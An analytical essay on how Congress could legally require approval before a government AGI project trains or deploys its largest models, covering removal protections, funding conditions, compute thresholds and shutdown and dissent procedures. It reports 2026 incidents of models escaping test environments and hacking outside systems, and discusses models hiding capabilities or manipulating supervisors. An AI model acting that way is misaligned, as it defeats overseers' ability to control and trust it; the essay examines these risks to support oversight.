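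The known exceptions don't help much either. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI board would lack. The Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its functions, but may not "foist" them on the president. Congress could therefore have an independent board study the project and advise members how to vote, but it could not give its own advisers a binding veto, because *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars Congress from giving executive power to officials it can remove.

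Voting rules could replace some of the lost protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority, before an agency acts. Suppose an AGI board has five seats and a training run needs four yes votes. If the president dismisses two members who oppose the run, the other three cannot approve it, and the ban stays in force until he fills at least one of the empty seats. A Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm his nominee.

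For this to work, the statute would have to base the required number of votes on all five seats, not just the occupied ones, and bar the president from filling seats with acting members. The Senate would also have to avoid long recesses, when the Constitution lets a president fill vacancies temporarily without it. Even then, members who wanted to keep their jobs would know that they might lose them for voting no. A Senate controlled by the president's party could confirm replacements quickly, and the House would have no say.

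If drafters included job protection anyway and the Court did not make another exception, it would probably strike out the protection and leave the board's powers in place, as it has done in earlier cases. The president would then control the board that was meant to restrain him. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency in that position.

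A backup clause would avoid this problem by transferring the decision to Congress if a court struck down the members' protection. Congress included a similar clause in its 1985 deficit-reduction law. When the Supreme Court decided in *Bowsher* that the head of Congress's audit office could not order spending cuts, the clause took effect and the cuts needed a joint resolution.

### A committee of congressional leaders

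A small committee of Congress could meet within hours, and the president could not dismiss its members. Jeremy Stone (1984), the director of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed one for nuclear weapons in *Common Ground*. He accepted that a president might have only minutes to answer a nuclear attack and had to be able to do so alone. But the United States also planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, and he thought the president would have hours or longer to make that decision. He wanted the president to ask a Nuclear Planning Committee of Congress for permission to use them first, which the committee could refuse.

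In the early 1970s Senator William Fulbright proposed banning the first use of nuclear weapons without explicit authorisation from the full Congress, except in a declared war. The Senate rejected his amendment by 68 to 10. Requiring approval from a committee instead addressed the objection that Congress could not assemble in time. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations added that the president already had to consult America's NATO allies before using nuclear weapons first in Europe. He would therefore have had time to consult leaders in Washington too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986).

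For an AGI project, a committee would also make secrecy easier, since only a few people would need to see the classified submission. The legal problem is that the committee's vote would make an otherwise illegal training run legal without the House or the Senate passing anything. Under *Chadha*, not even a full chamber can change the law by itself, and the president's agreement would not fix the problem.

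Constitutional lawyers disagreed about whether Stone's statute was valid when the Federation of American Scientists convened them in November 1985 to discuss it. Allan Ides, a law professor, read it as a valid ban on first use that authorized the committee to lift the ban. Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, argued that *Chadha* did not apply to many areas of foreign policy in which Congress and the president share power. Banks (1986), in *First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, likewise concluded that neither *Chadha* nor the Constitution ruled out the committee. But John Norton Moore, another law professor, thought that the committee's power was unconstitutional and that the statute interfered with the president's command of the armed forces. Stephen Carter also rejected it. He thought Congress could halt a conflict once it had begun, but only by a vote of at least one full chamber.

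In a later case, from 1991, the Supreme Court struck down a board through which nine members of Congress could veto decisions by the authority that ran Washington's airports. The Court held that if the veto was an executive power, agents of Congress could not use it, and if it was a legislative power, Congress had to pass a law. The same reasoning would apply to a committee that approved training runs. Tiefer's argument about foreign policy might still persuade a court, but a president who wanted to ignore the committee would have good grounds to call it unconstitutional.

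The lawsuit could also end badly for Congress. A court might remove only the committee's power and keep the ban, so the project would need an ordinary law to proceed. Or it might decide that Congress would not have passed the ban without that power, and strike down both.

Some critics objected to the idea on grounds unrelated to *Chadha*. *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that a small committee had no more right than one person to put the whole country at risk. Frye thought that leaders might encourage a president instead of restraining him, although they would at least share responsibility. The MX missile supports his concern, since the House Armed Services Committee backed it far more strongly than the full House did. A leadership committee could still be useful without binding power, because the president could consult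 it early and it could tell him privately what the two chambers were likely to accept.

### An enacted law for each use

O'Keefe would give the decision to Congress as a whole. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas in which government AI could seriously damage liberty, and ban AI from them by default. He suggests listing criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal. The two branches would negotiate, Congress could amend the terms, and an ordinary law would then permit only that deployment. The Posse Comitatus Act is similar. It forbids using regular troops for domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it.

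He compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate examines department heads but not most junior staff, which makes sense when each of them can do only limited harm. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head.

One of his examples is a system that combines tax-funded camera footage, purchased data, mortgage applications and intelligence, searches them for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It might catch thousands of criminals, but a president could also use it against his opponents while sparing his allies. Defendants would struggle to prove in court that the government had singled them out.

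Congress could try to prevent such abuse with general rules, and O'Keefe supports some, including a requirement that government AI obey the law. But he thinks a capable system would find gaps in any set of rules, and using a gap is legal by definition. Members of Congress would find it easier to judge a particular system, with its test results and safeguards in front of them, than to foresee every system an agency might build. They could also reject a system for reasons that nobody had thought to put in a statute.

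O'Keefe's reasons mostly concern abuse of power by the people in charge, while Hastings-Woodhouse worries more about an AI system that escapes human control. This helps explain why he exempts testing and development and she wants approval before training. A drafter who wants Congress to approve covered runs therefore cannot copy his scheme unchanged. Elected members are the right people to decide whether the government may use AI to investigate citizens, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a run is technically safe. An independent board could assess safety and report to Congress before the vote. The board would only advise, so *Slaughter* would probably not be an obstacle. O'Keefe also proposes a research office inside Congress, which could do much of the board's work.

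### Using money to reinforce the decision

A funding condition, which bars spending on an action until a stated event occurs, could reinforce a vote of Congress, a board's approval or a notice rule. The event could be a joint resolution, a board's certificate or the end of a 15-day notice period. The event could not be a binding vote of a congressional committee, which would have the same defect under *Chadha*.

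Congress used a funding condition to keep American forces out of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia after 15 August 1973. As Stone recounts, the government could spend nothing on fighting there "unless specifically authorized hereafter by Congress". The condition covered money Congress had already provided as well as any it provided later.

That wording matters because some federal money lasts for several years, or until an agency has spent it. Conditions in annual spending bills often cover only the money in that bill, and they usually expire with the fiscal year. Suppose Congress gives an AGI project $10 billion to use over five years, and the project spends $3 billion in the first year. If Congress then adds a condition that covers only the second year's new money, the project can still start a training run with the remaining $7 billion. A permanent condition on all funds, whenever Congress provided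 them, would prevent this.

Private money is harder to control, as the Arcee AI arrangement suggests. Aschenbrenner expects the government to form a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies, or to work with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing. A company might then secure the computing for a much larger run through an arrangement like Arcee AI's. The condition could also bar officials from working on an unapproved run during paid hours, or from supplying data, buildings or electricity for it. That would stop federal staff from directing the work, but a company could still train the model on its own and offer it to the government later, so the statute would need a separate ban on using a model from an unapproved run.

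Funding conditions also become weaker as a project advances. O'Keefe wants Congress to fund prototypes generously, partly so that companies will take part even though Congress might reject the final system. By the time of the vote, the government would have paid for most of the development, and deploying the system might cost comparatively little. The law may also be less certain at that stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Can Congress Limit the President's Power to Launch Nuclear Weapons?* says that Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to fund it, but that limits on weapons already in the arsenal raise a long-standing dispute over war powers. A president could similarly dispute limits on a trained model that the military already has.

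### Would Congress approve everything, or nothing?

One objection to an enacted law is that a Congress led by the president's party would approve whatever he asked for. The past cases can't rule this out, because the opposing party controlled at least one chamber during all three completed approvals: the House in 1985, the Senate in 2002 and both chambers in 2008.

Such Congresses do sometimes refuse. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and they had promised for years to repeal Barack Obama's health law. Three Republican senators voted with the Democrats, and the Senate rejected the final repeal bill by 51 to 49. Eight Republican senators also voted against Reagan's MX money when their party controlled the Senate. When the majority is narrow, a few defections from the president's party can defeat a bill he supports.

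Still, members who break with their president on healthcare may follow him on national security, especially if he tells them that China is close behind. The objection is partly right, and an approval requirement would be weakest when one party controlled the White House and both chambers. A board or a notice rule would not do better at those times. The president could replace a board's members with a friendly Senate's consent, and he would need no votes under a notice rule. A vote of both chambers would at least make him explain the project to Congress, and it would put each member on record.

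The opposite objection is that a divided Congress would approve nothing. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a real problem, but thinks it would be worse to let AI transform the executive branch without stronger congressional oversight. He also limits the damage by keeping the list of Protected Use Cases short, so that many agencies could adopt AI without a vote. Divided government doesn't always prevent approval, either. A Democratic Congress approved George W. Bush's agreement with India just before an election.

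The India agreement had wide support in both parties, though, and an AGI project under Trump might not. Democrats in the next House could reject a safe and useful training run because they distrusted him or wanted to deny him a success. An expedited procedure that forced them to vote would not prevent this. The harm from a rejection would depend on how far ahead the United States was. If the project were two years ahead of China, it could answer members' concerns and ask again in six months, but the same delay could erase a three-month lead.

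## Which training runs and deployments should need approval

Every vote on an AGI project takes time and could end in refusal, so a statute should require one only for important decisions. The drafter must decide whether Congress votes before the project trains a model, before anyone uses it, or both. The statute also needs a trigger, a measurable fact about a training run or use that makes approval necessary.

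### Approval before training, or only before use

O'Keefe would have Congress vote only before a system is used, because agencies must develop and test the system before they can give Congress something well specified to judge. He also expects agencies that know a vote is coming to brief the committees during development and ask which tests to run, so members would have the results by the time they voted.

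Before training, the project could tell members of Congress its plans for the model's size, its training data and the building's security. It could only forecast whether the system would be able to help someone design a biological weapon.

But the same uncertainty is a reason to vote early. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a catastrophe could begin while a model is still in training, or while only the project's own staff are using it. A spy could steal the weights, the numbers that training produces, and then run a copy of the model with enough chips. Someone inside the project could misuse the model. A sufficiently capable model might copy itself to outside machines, manipulate its supervisors, or speed up AI research until people could no longer keep track of it. A vote just before deployment would come too late to prevent any of these.

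Events in 2026 made part of this argument less speculative. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the real systems of three organisations from test environments run by outside firms. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access. OpenAI has also reported that an agent reached an outside system during training.

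Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, cited these incidents when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would regulate development as well as deployment. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

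The incidents are strong evidence against leaving testing unregulated. The companies were not serving customers when these models broke into other people's computers, so a law that covered only deployment would not have applied. The incidents are weaker evidence for a vote before training. Most of them happened in tests of models that the companies had already trained, and members of Congress voting months earlier could not have foreseen a badly configured network. An early vote would have helped only if Congress had made isolation from outside networks a condition of the run.

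A better reason to vote before training is that a ban on training is easier to police than a ban on use. A run that uses a million chips for 145 days needs a large staff and a lot of electricity, and auditors would have months to notice it. Once the model exists, a few officials could put it to a forbidden use within minutes, so a president inclined to ignore the statute could do so much more easily.

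Early votes also have drawbacks that late ones do not. If Congress refuses a run, nobody learns whether the model would have been safe or useful. Members might also approve every plan because they see nothing alarming in it, and then feel bound to approve the finished model.

The best compromise is probably to require a vote before the largest training runs, leave smaller ones to the project, and require another vote before deployment. This would keep most of the freedom to experiment that O'Keefe wants, while giving Congress a say before the project builds its most powerful models. Testing would have to be exempt from the approval requirement, because members need test results for the second vote.

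O'Keefe warns that agencies could use an exemption for testing and development to get around the ban, though he thinks a careful definition can prevent this. For example, an agency might give a system to 500 intelligence analysts for two years and call it a pilot. To prevent this, the statute could treat a use as a test only if nobody relies on the results for a real decision and the system has no connection to live networks. It could also limit each test to a fixed period, such as 90 days.

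The Sanders–Casar bill would also cover both stages, but approval would come from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need permission to develop or distribute certain advanced models and again to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would be an outside check on a company, but if it reviewed a government AGI project, one member of the president's cabinet would be approving another's work.

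### What counts as deployment in a government project

For a company, deployment usually means release to customers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), uses roughly that meaning. It defines deploying a system as giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", whether by selling or publishing it. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them.

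That definition would miss much of what a government project might do. The Energy Department could use its own model for years without giving anyone outside the department access. If it then gave the model to an intelligence agency, the department's lawyers could argue that the developer was the United States and that the model had never left the developer's custody. The bill also applies only to a "person" who deploys a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, and an agency that runs a model for its own purposes may not be engaged in commerce.

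The gap is odd because the same bill tells the Energy Department to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. If the government took that option, the bill's ban on deployment might not cover the resulting project.

A statute for a government AGI project should therefore name federal departments and their contractors, and define deployment by what they do with the system. It could cover these acts:

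- giving the system to officials or contractors outside the project for use in their work
- letting the system carry out AI research with little human supervision
- moving a copy of the weights out of the approved site
- connecting the system to the internet or to a military, intelligence or police network.

AI research is the hardest of these to define. Casar said the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A ban on every use of AI in AI research would stop engineers from asking a model to find mistakes in their code, which they already do every day. The statute could instead require Congress's approval before the project lets a system start training runs or change its own training without a person agreeing each time. That rule could become a formality if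 the system proposed 300 experiments a day, because the person in charge would soon approve them without reading them. A limit on the share of the project's computing power that the system may direct would be harder to weaken in this way.

Moving the weights matters because the recipient can then use the model without the project's help. If the intelligence agencies in the earlier example already held a copy, only their willingness to obey the law would stop them from using it before Congress voted. Publishing the weights is even more serious, because nobody can recall them. The statute would need an exception for backup copies, provided they stay in equally secure buildings.

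Connecting a model to military or intelligence systems should require approval even when the model cannot give orders. A system that only summarises intercepted messages still influences whom the government investigates or attacks. O'Keefe's suggested list leaves out military operations abroad, but Congress would probably also want to vote before an AGI system helped choose targets in a foreign war, although a president's constitutional objections would be strongest there.

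O'Keefe would exempt narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, arguing that they are unlikely to replace civil servants on a destabilising scale. An AGI project might well produce such systems, for example a model that only recognises ships in satellite photographs. But the exemption should depend on what a system can do, so a general model that an agency instructs only to translate documents should not qualify. The model keeps its other abilities, and someone can change the instructions later.

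### Counting the operations in a training run

For training, the usual proposal is a compute threshold, a trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its great advantage is that the project can work out the number before it starts. For ordinary language models, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each piece of text, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 170 trillion tokens takes about 5×10²⁷ operations, the size of the Energy Department's run in the earlier example. Inspectors could check that figure against the number of chips used and the hours they ran. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that computing is easier to observe than ability.

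The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure President Biden used in a 2023 order on AI that has since been revoked. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The lower figure is less certain because the sponsors' early summary doesn't give one.

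Thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are too low for a government AGI project. The Energy Department's data centre, running its million chips at 40 per cent utilisation, would pass the first in seven hours and the second in under three days, so Congress would be voting on routine experiments. A threshold of 2×10²⁷ would limit votes to the largest runs, since the same data centre would take 58 days to reach it.

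But a higher threshold is easier to avoid. If the statute counted each run separately, the project could split the big run into three of about 1.7×10²⁷ operations, each below the threshold, by stopping twice, saving the model and resuming. California's 2025 law on frontier AI prevents companies from doing this by counting the operations used in the original training together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

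The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's test is whether a system "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't specify whether earlier stages of training count, which leaves lawyers room to argue about them. An approval requirement also has to apply before the training happens, so it should add the operations the project plans to use to those it has already used. It would also need to define "material modification", or the project could describe new training as maintenance. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists that term among those a House draft would define.

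Adding up the operations from every stage would still miss some important changes. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score, and this can be cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that turning its V3 model into R1, which reasons at length before answering, cost $294,000, or about 5 per cent of the roughly $5.6 million spent on V3's main training. R1 scored roughly twice as high as V3 on a difficult mathematics contest. If Congress had approved V3, the change to R1 would have added little to the total under a rule based on operations alone.

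AI companies have faced a similar question in deciding when to retest a model. As of 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. It is a better guide to ability than the raw count, but engineers have to estimate how much each improvement is worth, and a project that wanted to avoid a vote could choose a low estimate.

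A project can also make a small model by training it on a larger one's answers, which engineers call distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into smaller models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. New York's legislature addressed distillation in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed that June, which covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A federal statute could add the operations used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total. That would be difficult if the Energy Department distilled a company's model, because the company might not disclose how it trained the model.

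Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. If efficiency doubles every year, then in two years the department could match its 5×10²⁷-operation model with 1.25×10²⁷ operations, and the run would no longer need approval under a threshold of 2×10²⁷. Operation counts are already an unreliable guide to which model is better. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing to train GPT-5 than the weaker GPT-4.5.

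Finally, a training threshold doesn't cover the computing used to run a model. An agency can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, and can get more work done by running many copies at once. If the Energy Department used its million chips to run the finished model, they could in theory produce about 40 million tokens a second, as much text as some 20 million fast typists. The same model on a hundred chips would be far less powerful, so whether a deployment needs approval should depend partly on its scale.

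### Tests of ability, money and the size of the data centre

A capability test would trigger approval when a model could do something dangerous, however little the project had spent training it. The Sanders–Casar bill includes such a trigger. It would ban systems with what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

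Congress could not use a test to decide whether a training run may begin, because the model would not exist yet. The project could, however, test the model at intervals during the run and stop when it passed the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends setting the level at which staff must report an ability well below the level at which work must halt. That would give the project's leaders some warning and, under an approval requirement, time to prepare a submission before they had to stop.

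Writing the tests would be hard too. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that most companies' danger thresholds were vague. Only xAI's framework named the tests the company would use, and xAI had not decided what scores would trigger a response. Biden's order made companies disclose the results of safety tests but did not require any particular tests.

General descriptions of ability are even harder to apply. Sanders and Casar's early summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as a system that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The first definition would outlaw an AGI project's stated goal. Under the second, a system that only equalled people might be lawful,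 and the project would have a strong reason to report that its model did not quite exceed them.

Tests could miss dangerous abilities, particularly if the project runs them itself. Staff under pressure to finish could choose easy questions for a safety test or give up after a few attempts to make the model misbehave. The model might also hide what it can do, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes in its definition of scheming. Congress could require outside testers who have full access to the model and answer to Congress's own research office rather than to the project. They would be more likely to catch honest mistakes, but current methods cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. If testers fail to make a model design a weapon, they may only have tried the wrong approach.

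Spending is a more familiar trigger, since Congress used it for the MX missile, but the cost of a training run depends heavily on the accounting. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, a run using a million chips for 145 days would cost about $7 billion. If the Energy Department already owned the chips and counted only electricity, at 1.2 kilowatts a chip and 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, the same run would cost about $290 million. A $1 billion threshold would therefore cover the run only if the department counted the cost of the chips as well as the electricity.

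The statute could prevent this by valuing all computing at its market rental price, no matter who owns the chips or pays for them. That would also cover a run that a company paid for on the government's behalf. But the trigger would then be another way of counting operations, and a less stable one, because the project could do more training for the same money as chips became cheaper.

Congress could also require approval for AGI training at any government-controlled site with enough computing capacity. It could take the threshold from a Senate bill that lapsed with the 118th U.S. Congress, which defined a covered data centre as machines in one location with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 of the chips in the Energy Department example. A site exactly at the limit would need about four years for the department's run, so a project that needed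 to finish sooner would have to use a larger one. The project could not avoid the requirement by splitting the run into stages, but it could do so by linking eleven smaller sites with fast cables, so the statute should treat connected sites as one.

### How the triggers compare

The table below applies each trigger to three versions of the Energy Department's plan. In the first, the department trains the model in a single run of 5×10²⁷ operations. In the second, it divides the same training into three equal parts. In the third, it makes an equally capable model by distillation, using 10,000 chips and a hundredth of the computing (5×10²⁵ operations).

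| Trigger | Single run | Three equal parts | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Vote before training | Vote before training | Vote before training |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | Vote before training | Vote before training | No vote |
| More than 2×10²⁷, each run alone | Vote before training | No vote | No vote |
| More than 2×10²⁷, adding all stages | Vote before training | Vote before second part | No vote, unless the larger model's operations count |
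| Capability test | Vote if the model passes during training | Vote if the model passes during training | Vote if the model passes during training |
| $1 billion at rental prices | Vote before training | Vote before training | No vote |
| Site above 10²⁰ operations a second | Vote before training | Vote before training | No vote |
| Type of use | Vote before use | Vote before use | Vote before use |

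Dividing the run into three would evade only the high threshold that applies to each run separately. Each part would still be 17 times the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, so the department would need to divide the run into 50 parts to evade that one. A low threshold is therefore harder to evade, but it would cover so many small runs that members might stop reading the submissions.

The cheaper model is the more serious problem. Only the 10²⁵ threshold, of all the size measures in the table, would cover it, and the next improvement in algorithms might bring it below that too. A capability test could catch it if the testers did their work well. A ban based on the type of use would also cover it, because the ban would apply however the project made the model. Even if the department trained the model without a vote, the agencies could not lawfully use it to analyse intercepted communications until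 Congress approved.

For training, a high threshold applied to all stages combined looks better than one applied to each run separately. Outside testing should catch capable models that fall below it. For deployment, the list of uses that need approval should apply to every general-purpose model, including any whose training didn't need approval. The same reasoning would apply to the models that many agencies buy from companies, but a statute limited to a government AGI project wouldn't cover those, so a broader law such as O'Keefe's would have to.

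The drafter could also forbid officials to divide or relabel a run to avoid a vote. Similarly, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking one into smaller amounts to avoid the report is a crime. But prosecutors have to prove that purpose, and engineers often stop and restart training for ordinary technical reasons. The rule would deter flagrant evasion, but the law would still need to add the stages together.

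### Who may change the threshold

Any numerical threshold in the statute will go out of date, and the people with the best information about when to change it will work for the project. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose to Congress a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

A similar clause would be especially useful for a government project. If the energy secretary were in charge of a training run of 5×10²⁷ operations and could change the threshold alone, the simplest way to avoid a vote would be to raise the threshold to 6×10²⁷. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal procedure, both chambers would have to approve the increase first.

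The clause would do less to keep the threshold from becoming too lax. As algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall below the threshold, and a secretary whose project benefited would have no reason to propose lowering it. Congress could lower it by ordinary law, but the president could veto that law. The bill also sets no deadline for a vote on the secretary's proposals, so even a sensible change could wait in committee for years.

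A drafter could deal with this by making the threshold easier to lower than to raise. Raising it would require a joint resolution, while the statute could lower it automatically on a set schedule. If the threshold began at 2×10²⁷ and halved every year, it would be 2.5×10²⁶ after three years, and Congress could stop the schedule by law if algorithms improved more slowly than expected. The statute could also let the president set a lower threshold at any time, since that would only restrict his own project further, and a later president could raise it again up to the scheduled figure.

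If the threshold fell automatically, more training runs would need Congress's approval as chips became faster, including some that posed little danger. Members could freeze the threshold, but they would have to do so openly, by passing a law.

The same rule should apply to the statute's other definitions. If the Energy Department could decide by regulation what counts as a test, a narrow system or a material modification, it could exempt a run or a use from approval without changing the number.

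## What the president must submit and what the approval should say

The statute should list what the president must submit, because an administration that wants quick approval has good reason to send very little. The table shows what a submission for the Energy Department's run of 5×10²⁷ operations might contain.

| Part of the submission | For the Energy Department's run | Why Congress needs it |
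|---|---|---|
| System and computing | 5 trillion parameters, 170 trillion tokens, a million chips for about 145 days, and the rules of behaviour the model will learn | Auditors can compare the run with the plan |
| Test results | Results from smaller models trained in the same way, and a forecast for this one | Members can see which dangerous abilities to expect |
| Security | Who can reach the weights, and what happened when outside experts tried to steal them | A thief with enough chips could run the model |
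| Users and uses | Project staff and named testers, for testing only | Any other use is then plainly a breach |
| Chain of command | The officials who can instruct the model or change its safeguards | Members know whom to question, and how few people control the system |
| Shutdown | Who can stop the run, and how long it took in the last drill | The danger may appear during training |
| Dissent | Objections from technical staff, with the project's replies | The project's leaders may prefer to leave them out |

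Before a deployment, O'Keefe would ask for a technical description, test results, and the permitted users and uses. The items on shutdown and dissent come from Hastings-Woodhouse, who wanted the project's own board to have that information.

AI companies set out rules of behaviour for their models in documents called model specifications or constitutions, which they use in training. O'Keefe points out that these documents combine firm prohibitions with descriptions of good character that no statute could define. Members of Congress could question officials about such a document much as they question a nominee about past conduct. They would want to know whom the model obeys and what it will refuse to do even for the president.

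Before training, test results are the weakest part of a submission. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a team with no part in managing the risks to estimate the probability of each kind of disaster before each stage. Experts disagree so widely that a single estimate would mean little, but a change from one model to the next would be informative. If the team put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent for the last model and 4 per cent for this one, members of Congress could ask why the estimate had risen.

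Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and that the project will probably have to pause as a result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and AI developers have no method that could support such a figure. A statute that demanded a complete safety case would therefore come close to banning large runs. It would be better to make the project list what it could not establish and let members decide whether to approve the run anyway.

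She proposes letting any member of the technical staff order an immediate shutdown. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a shutdown, but only through the same person, because a data centre cut off from outside networks can't have a remote off switch. An employee could abuse the power to order a shutdown to sabotage the project, but an hour's pause would cost about $2 million at the rental price used earlier, which is worth paying to check a serious warning.

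Her model for dissent is a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An employee who thinks a decision is unsafe can take the objection to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and appeal the result. In her version for AI, a surrogate could argue the case so the employee stays anonymous. The submission should include every objection the panel failed to settle, in the employee's own words. Because the president controls the submission's contents, staff also need a protected way to tell Congress about omissions. Existing protection for contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove about a model that does not exist yet.

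### The permanent rules

The statute itself needs only a few operative clauses. In plain words, they could read:

1. No federal officer, employee or contractor may begin or continue a covered run or a covered deployment unless a joint resolution approves it.
2. A joint resolution approves a run or use only if Congress enacts it after this law, and if it names that run or use and refers to this section. Providing money for a project, or requiring reports on it, is not approval.
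3. An approval lasts for the period it gives, or for one year if it gives none.
4. Any change to the system, its users or its uses needs a new approval, unless the existing one permits the change.
5. If the project breaks an essential condition, it must stop. It may resume if it reports the breach within 24 hours and repairs it. If it does not report in time, or breaks an essential condition again, the approval ends.

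The first clause needs the words "or continue" because a ban only on beginning a run would not stop one already under way when its approval expired.

An approval that expires gives Congress more power over a deployment than a permanent one would. To end a permanent approval, Congress would need to pass a new law, which the president could veto. Once an approval expires, the president needs a new law to continue the deployment, and either chamber can refuse to pass it. But agencies come to depend on a system, and after three years members might feel they had no choice but to renew. The first approval should therefore be short, and the agency should keep enough trained people to do the work without the system.

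O'Keefe suggests that in especially risky cases, failure to comply with any one safeguard should void the whole approval. That would strongly deter violations, but it could also lead people to hide mistakes. An engineer who found a copy of the weights on the wrong server would know that reporting it might end a $7 billion run. The 24-hour rule gives the project a reason to report such mistakes. Limiting the essential conditions to serious matters would also help, so that a late report to a committee did not shut down the data centre.

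The breach itself triggers the fifth clause. If a committee had to vote that a breach had occurred, the clause would be a legislative veto. An inspector general could investigate and alert Congress, but the president can dismiss inspectors general, so the approval should not depend on their findings either.

### An approval for the Energy Department's run

Under those rules, the joint resolution for a particular run can be short:

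1. Congress approves, under the approval statute, the training run that the president described in his submission of 1 March 2027.
2. The Energy Department may use up to 5.5×10²⁷ operations at the site named in the submission, and only for the stages of training described there.
3. The department must start by 1 June 2027. Its permission to train under paragraph 2 ends on 31 December 2027.
4. For as long as it keeps the weights, the department must keep the model off outside networks, keep every copy at the site, and have an officer on duty who can shut the system down.
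5. Only project staff and the testers named in the submission may use the model. They may use it only for testing, and nobody may rely on its answers for any other purpose.
6. After the run, the department may use up to 5×10²⁵ more operations to correct faults in safety or security. It must then repeat the tests.
7. Paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 are essential conditions.

The department asked for 5×10²⁷ operations, and the extra 10 per cent covers work it may have to repeat after hardware failures. Even if it started on the last permitted day and used the whole allowance, it would finish in early November. The security conditions have no end date, because the weights would be just as dangerous after 31 December 2027.

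Suppose the department starts training on 1 June and finishes on 24 October, having used exactly 5×10²⁷ operations. Its engineers then want to use reinforcement learning to make the model better at reasoning, which would take another 2.5×10²⁶ operations and a week. This is 5 per cent of the original training compute. DeepSeek's reported cost for turning V3 into R1 was about the same share of V3's training cost.

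The new total, 5.25×10²⁷, is below the limit in paragraph 2, and the work would finish before the permission to train expires. The margin for hardware failures is therefore large enough to allow the kind of retraining that can greatly improve a model. Only the last words of paragraph 2, which limit the department to the stages described in the submission, would prohibit this retraining. If the submission had described "initial training and subsequent refinement", the retraining would be lawful. Committee staff should therefore insist on a separate figure for each stage.

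Paragraph 6 would not help the engineers, because it allows only a fifth of the operations they want, about 35 hours' work on the department's chips, and only to fix faults in safety or security. But without it, the department would need a new law to fix a model that had started giving out instructions for making a nerve agent. O'Keefe would likewise let an agency maintain an approved system and strengthen its cybersecurity without another vote, but not adapt it to riskier uses.

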